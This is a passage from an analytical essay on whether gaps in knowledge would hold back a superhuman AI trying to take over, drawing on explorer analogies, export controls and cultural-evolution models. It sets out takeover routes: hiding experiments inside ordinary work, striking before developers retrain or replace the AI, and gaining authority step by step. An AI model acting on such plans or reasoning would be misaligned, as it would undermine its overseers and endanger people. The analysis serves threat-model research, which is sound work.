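The incentives Fearon described also affect these estimates. Ahn suggested to Jo that China might be announcing prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Another expert pointed out that state-funded projects need to show results. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts. That may be true, but his company expects about a fifth of its 2026 business to come from China. The experts quoted in The Korea Herald work in South Korea, whose chipmakers compete with China's. Any of these people could still be right, but an AI forecasting China's progress would have to allow for their incentives.

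We also can't tell how much of the delay comes from missing knowledge, because the controls withhold machines and parts as well as know-how. An engineer who understood every detail of a Zeiss mirror would still need a factory able to make one. Owning a machine also doesn't provide all the knowledge needed to keep it running. More than 300 ASML systems operate in China, and according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the proportion of usable chips would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining the machines.

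### How secrets get out

The Shenzhen prototype also shows how people get around such controls. Its builders reportedly included former ASML engineers, who brought their know-how as TSMC's technicians did to Arizona. The team took parts from older, second-hand ASML machines and from used Nikon and Canon equipment, often bought through online auctions. Two large Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough of the older ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a new ban on sales would take time to affect them.

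Outsiders may not know whether an export control has failed. In June 2026, American officials worried that an EUV machine had reached China. Bakolia reported in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* that ASML denied shipping one. The South China Morning Post reported that people in the industry ridiculed the rumour.

An AI could learn secrets more easily than China, because their owners might reveal them when asking it for help. Filtering the subject out of the AI's training data would then make little difference. A company can keep its most sensitive work away from AI systems, but it gives up their help with that work, and its competitors may not be so careful.

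Stolen or leaked information can also be false, which matters more when the AI can't easily check it. If someone planted a bad recipe for a chip coating, the AI could find out by making the coating, which would take some time and materials. If someone planted a false account of how a government would respond to an attempted takeover, the AI might be able to check it only by attempting one.

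## Why a decisive advantage demands more knowledge than survival

The lost explorers needed only enough know-how to stay alive. King could know less about nardoo than every adult Yandruwandha and still survive, as long as he had food. An AI seeking a decisive strategic advantage would need more know-how, because it would have to outdo everyone who might stop it, and those people would have the same records, the same suppliers and AI tools of their own. If Burke had been able to buy a complete manual of Yandruwandha know-how in Melbourne in 1860, it might have saved his life, but it would not have let him take control of Cooper Creek from people who already knew everything in the manual.

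On King William Island, Amundsen had to survive, and it didn't matter how well anyone else was living. On his way to the South Pole, he also had to arrive before Robert Falcon Scott's British party, which he did by about five weeks. Dog sleds helped him win partly because Scott relied on them much less. If Scott's men had been just as good with dogs, Amundsen's skill with them would have kept him alive without putting him ahead.

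In one respect, competing is easier than surviving. A man who knows only half of what he needs to feed himself still starves, but a competitor who knows half of what is relevant can win if his rivals know less. So a gap in an AI's knowledge might do it little harm if everyone else had the same gap. This is also hard to see from the lost-explorer analogy, because the explorers were not competing with the people around them.

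### A larger share of the same technology

Grace, who compared the Stone Age genius Alice with the ordinary modern American Bob, also considers how much someone in Bob's position would gain from extra intelligence. A person's work pays for a small share of what their society has invented. Someone twice as clever as anybody else would therefore get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. An AI that earned ten times as much as a surgeon could rent more of the same computers that the surgeon can rent.

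Grace thinks people who expect more than this confuse what one person can do with what a society can do. A hundred thousand people working together for a few years sometimes produce fantastic new weapons, but that does not mean we should expect something slightly smarter than one person to produce better ones. Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took years to build the first atomic bombs even though John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, worked on it. She finds it plausible that the project would have needed twice as much labour without a few individuals, but suspects that they were mostly the people running it. A somewhat superhuman AI might likewise greatly speed up one research project without overtaking humanity in many at once.

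She allows an exception for problems where only the best individual counts. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, society as a whole can't either. The first AI to solve a ten would be only a little better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass everyone combined. A bid for power would probably involve both kinds of problem. One brilliant idea might break a security system, but holding on to power afterwards would take a lot of ordinary work in many places.

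Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace thinks that an AI should be compared with people who have AI tools. She accepts that an AI would use its own abilities more smoothly than a person uses a tool, just as someone good at mental arithmetic does arithmetic more often than someone who has to get out a calculator. But getting out a calculator takes very little time compared with making a large financial decision, so she expects this advantage to matter mainly in short, fast tasks. One of her examples is responding to a rapidly changing strategic situation, which is a worrying exception because a struggle for power might be such a situation.

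The idea of *strategy-stealing* extends the comparison to power. Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources and can use any strategy that a hostile AI can. If they split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each copying its strategy, they should expect to finish with about 99% of the resources. However, people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. They would also need trustworthy AI tools as capable as the hostile AI. Such tools would remove the AI's lead. Without them, its lead would come more from skill in using shared knowledge than from secret knowledge.

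### Many copies instead of one mind

The comparison with the Manhattan Project applies to a single mind, but anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of a trained AI. Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters. She thinks AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs that together were as capable as a million modern civilizations probably could.

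Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 100,000 people for three years, or 300,000 person-years of work. If 30,000 copies of an AI each worked ten times as fast as a person, they could do that much thinking in one year. The gap between one mind and a society would then depend on how many computers the AI could use.

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers, though, built and ran industrial plants. If construction took two of the three years and could not start until the thinking was finished, unlimited thinking would shorten the project only from three years to two. Grace similarly expects AI to make science very fast only where thinking is the main bottleneck, which she says is not the case in medicine. The copies might find a design that needed less construction, but nobody can say in advance how much time that would save.

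Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's two shop agents shared an underlying model and its blind spots, and a hundred thousand such agents would share them too. Sharing every finding immediately could make this worse, because wrong findings could spread as quickly as correct ones. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* says that imitation works well while imitators are few but fails badly when everyone is imitating other imitators, as when one jumpy wildebeest causes the whole herd to stampede. Some copies could test each finding independently before the rest used it, but this would take longer.

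Grace's claim is therefore much weaker for work that is mostly thinking if an AI can run many fast copies of itself. The claim remains fairly strong for work that requires building things or waiting for results, and for any AI that can't get the hardware to run them.

### When copying a record pays

An AI that needs to know something can copy the answer from a record or find out for itself. Researchers in cultural evolution have modelled the same choice in people and animals. *Model 18*, part of an online series of such models, is based on one that Alan Rogers published in 1988. A simplified version shows when copying is better.

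Suppose that getting something right brings a benefit *b*. Finding out for oneself always works, but costs *c*. Copying is free, but there is a chance *u* that the record is out of date, in which case it brings no benefit. Finding out then brings *b* − *c*, and copying brings an average of *b*(1 − *u*). Copying wins when

*b*(1 − *u*) > *b* − *c*

Subtracting *b* from both sides gives −*bu* > −*c*, which means that

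*u* < *c* / *b*

Copying is better than finding out firsthand when the chance that the record is out of date is smaller than the share of the benefit lost in finding out. The benefit is 10 in each of the following cases.

If running its own test reduces the AI's payoff from 10 to 8, the AI should copy a record only when the chance that the record is out of date is below 2 / 10, or 20%. At a 10% chance, copying is worth 9 on average, so the AI should copy. At 30%, copying is worth only 7, so the AI should test. Much ordinary technical work may be like this. For example, an AI would use a recent manual for a machine but check an old one.

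If finding out costs only 0.5, the limit falls to 5%. This might apply to software or mathematics, where an AI can often test an answer quickly and with few resources, so having records makes little difference. When that cost is zero, copying saves nothing, as *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) points out. The explorers are a poor guide to an AI in this position because they could not test every plant at Cooper Creek.

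If finding out subtracts 8 from the payoff, the limit rises to 80%. A record that is wrong three times out of four is still worth copying, because copying it brings 2.5 on average and finding out brings 2. Drug trials that last for years and repairs that require shutting down a power station might be examples. The lost-explorer analogy fits such fields best, because an AI would depend heavily on what people had already learned, and people could slow it down by withholding their records.

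Levy argues that a changing world would make an AI's knowledge obsolete, which amounts to saying that *u* would be high. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* notes that very rapid change counts against copying for this reason. But under the condition, the amount of change an AI can tolerate depends on how hard it is to find things out. If it is easy, the AI can stop copying and investigate for itself, whereas people who find it too hard to investigate have to go on using the old record.

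A record can also be wrong because it describes a different place. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, modelled a world where each place has its own best behaviour and newcomers keep arriving with habits suited to the place they left. Learners can't tell newcomers from locals. Copying a random person can spread if there isn't too much migration, but it never completely replaces learning for oneself. An AI that used a general manual to run a particular factory would have a similar problem, because the manual might describe how other factories work.

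The simple condition leaves out the harm that a wrong record can do. If following one does harm *h* on top of losing the benefit *b*, the limit becomes *c* / (*b* + *h*). With *b* = 10, *c* = 2 and *h* = 10, it falls from 20% to 10%. Following a wrong recipe is rarely as harmless as the simple condition assumes, and it clearly isn't when the recipe is for a poisonous plant.

A more cautious learner copies first and investigates only if the copied answer fails. This learner loses *c* only when the record is wrong, so the average gain is *b* − *uc*. If the record has a 30% chance of being out of date and *c* is 2, the gain is 9.4, compared with 8 for always finding out and 7 for always copying. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than learning alone. But it works only if the learner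 can tell that the copied answer has failed, and Wills could not tell because the nardoo flour filled him up.

### Why reading alone gives no lead

So far the condition concerns one learner. Rogers modelled a whole population whose members choose between copying others and finding things out themselves. Copying is attractive when many people are finding things out, so more people copy. Fewer are then left to notice when the world changes, and the copiers increasingly repeat one another's outdated answers. The population settles where copying does no better than finding out, so people are on average exactly as well off as if nobody could copy. This result is known as *Rogers' paradox*.

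Katherine Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI to this model. They simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who tried to find it for themselves incurred a small penalty and failed about a third of the time. Those who found it were more likely to survive. The AI took on the population's average understanding at the end of each step, and people could learn from it without a penalty. In the long run, the population's average understanding settled at 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as when people could only learn alone.

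The simulated AI discovers nothing and knows only what people know on average, updated as that changes, so we can infer little from the result about how powerful a superhuman AI could become. But the result helps explain why an AI could not overtake people just by reading what they write. To get ahead, it would need to make its own discoveries and stop others from copying them.

Grace thinks moderately superhuman AIs would normally sell their work like everyone else, with the proceeds going to their owners, and would have no more reason than a household to build up a private stock of knowledge. An AI that wanted power would have a reason to keep discoveries private, but it would still have to do enough useful work to keep its computers running, and its owners might be expecting any discovery it held back.

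### An operation that nobody has carried out

The copying condition requires that there is a record to copy and that the AI can find out what it needs without doing itself more harm than good. Both may be false for taking over the world. No AI has done it, so there is no record of how. Finding out by trying might do the AI more harm than good, because people could respond to a failed attempt by shutting it down.

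This supports a sceptical argument about sudden takeovers. Thinking harder about the same data brings diminishing returns, so an AI facing an unfamiliar task eventually needs new data. AlphaGo Zero could generate its own because Go played on a computer is still real Go, but a simulated government is only a model of a real one. An AI would therefore have to learn how to take over the world by trying. Most early attempts at anything difficult fail, and people would notice these failures. The AI might try to experiment in secret, but it would have to learn to do that too, and it could give itself away while learning.

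The argument holds even for an AI that reasons perfectly, because it could still not know which of several plausible plans would work. AlphaZero would beat any human at chess, but it could not do so without any relevant data about the game.

One reply is that most of the steps in a takeover would not be new. People have founded companies, won contracts, influenced officials and broken into computers many times, and have left plenty of records of how they did it. Experience with the separate steps can help a first attempt at the whole succeed. The first crew to attempt a Moon landing, in 1969, succeeded largely because engineers and astronauts had tested so many parts of the mission in earlier flights and simulators.

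Those tests were public, however, and some of them killed people. The Moon also couldn't react to them, unlike human opponents. Parts that work separately can still fail together, and a test may not reproduce the conditions that matter. Engineers can test a satellite in a vacuum chamber, but they can't remove the Earth's gravity, and they may not find out what breaks after four years in space. Dividing a plan into familiar parts therefore reduces what an AI would have to learn, but it would still need to try the whole plan.

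History also offers partial precedents, such as coups and conquests. Henrich described an older one to Patel, in which the Inuit spread from northern Alaska across the Arctic to Greenland and displaced a people called the Dorset. The Inuit had dogs and sleds, boats for whaling, bows and arrows, and social practices that kept distant groups in contact. The Dorset had no bows, and had probably lost other technology as they spread out and their communities drifted apart. The Inuit's know-how brought them dominance as well as survival. But they had tools that their rivals lacked, whereas an AI in a documented civilization would face rivals who could buy most of what it could.

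The most serious reply is that an AI could learn a lot without making anything that looked like an attempt. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a world with very many fast AI systems, each of which has seen far more data about its field than any person has. They would gather that data by doing their jobs. An AI that helped thousands of people negotiate would learn how people behave under pressure, and nobody would think of this as a rehearsal. It could also hide small experiments among ordinary activity, for instance by varying the wording of its advice.

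This reply works well for skills that people use every day, but less well for what happens after people realize that an AI is trying to take power, since ordinary work contains few examples of that. A simulation would help only as far as its designer already knew how people would react.

The lack of data also doesn't mean an AI would never try. According to *can the ai afford to wait*, an AI might have to choose between acting before it has enough resources to succeed and waiting, at the risk that its developers change its goals or replace it with a newer model. An AI that expected to be replaced within months might accept poor odds. If it failed, people would learn from the attempt, but so might later AIs that read about it.

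The argument is a good reason to expect early attempts to fail, especially sudden ones by AIs not far above human ability. It is a much weaker reason to expect every attempt to fail, because the people defending themselves would have no practice either and might learn only from a real attempt.

### Ranking the remaining gaps

How much a knowledge gap would hold back an AI seeking dominance depends on whether its plan needs the knowledge, whether the AI can manage without it or acquire it without arousing suspicion, and whether its rivals lack it too. The table starts with the gaps that seem most serious for a slightly superhuman AI trying to seize power within days or weeks.

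| Gap | Is it needed? | Can the AI bypass it? | Can the AI close it unnoticed? | Do rivals face it too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented operations | Yes, for any sudden takeover | Partly, by using familiar steps | Some of the steps, but hardly the whole | Yes; nobody has practised stopping one |
| Opponents' reactions | Yes | Partly, with plans that allow for many reactions | Everyday reactions, but not reactions to an open bid for power | Yes; people can't fully predict the AI either |
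| Bodily skill | Yes, for electricity, repairs and building | Yes, by hiring people, while they cooperate | Partly, with robots doing ordinary jobs | No; people have hands |
| Secrets | Depends on the plan | Often, by rediscovering them or changing the plan | Sometimes, if users reveal them | Partly; governments and companies also keep secrets from one another |
| Local facts | Yes, but which ones depends on the plan | Often, by buying a product or service | Mostly, through ordinary work | Partly; people know their own workplaces best |

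Lacking bodily skill is a bigger obstacle for an AI than lacking secret information, mainly because people have that skill already, and hired technicians might stop working for an AI that openly seized power. A secret is less of a problem if the AI has another plan that doesn't require it.

Which gaps matter most depends on the AI's ability and its timetable. The next table ranks them by judgement, not measurement, from 1 (matters most) to 5 (matters least). "Vastly superhuman" means better at reasoning than all human experts working together, and "slow" means over years or decades.

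| Gap | Slightly superhuman, quick | Slightly superhuman, slow | Vastly superhuman, quick | Vastly superhuman, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented operations | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Opponents' reactions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bodily skill | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Secrets | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Local facts | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

For a slightly superhuman AI, local facts are the least important gap in its knowledge if it tries to seize power quickly, and the most important if it tries to outcompete people over decades. A quick seizure requires knowing a great deal about a few places, which the AI may already have learned about through its work. The slower route requires running many businesses better than rivals who know their own customers, machines and staff. These facts keep changing, so the AI has to keep learning them. It has time to do so, which the explorers lacked, but its competitors are learning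 too, with their own AI tools. Grace suggests that in contests like these, one side may soon match the other's advances, so that brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers and little changes.

A vastly superhuman AI would need less data to learn any given thing, would combine familiar steps into a new plan more easily, and could probably rediscover most trade secrets. It still couldn't deduce a random key. It also couldn't reliably predict a decision that people had not yet made, since some systems are hard for anyone to forecast. Grace's example is the weather, which even a very capable AI probably couldn't predict much further ahead than people do. If politics is like the weather, opponents' reactions remain the largest gap in the AI's knowledge, however intelligent it is. But the gap would be much smaller if a few powerful people make the important decisions and behave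 fairly consistently.

Greater ability would improve an AI's physical skills only after a delay. A vastly superhuman AI might design excellent robots, but someone would have to build them, and a takeover lasting a few weeks would leave little time for that. Over decades, people would probably build the robots anyway because they are useful.

Unprecedented operations matter least on the slow route because there may be no single operation to carry out. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes cases where one AI could take over alone, or a group could by coordinating, from cases where AIs would together disempower almost everyone by each seeking power over the same period. In the last case, each AI would need to know only how to take its own next step, such as winning a contract or persuading a manager to give it more authority, rather than how to take over the world. People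 have left ample records of how to win contracts and persuade managers.
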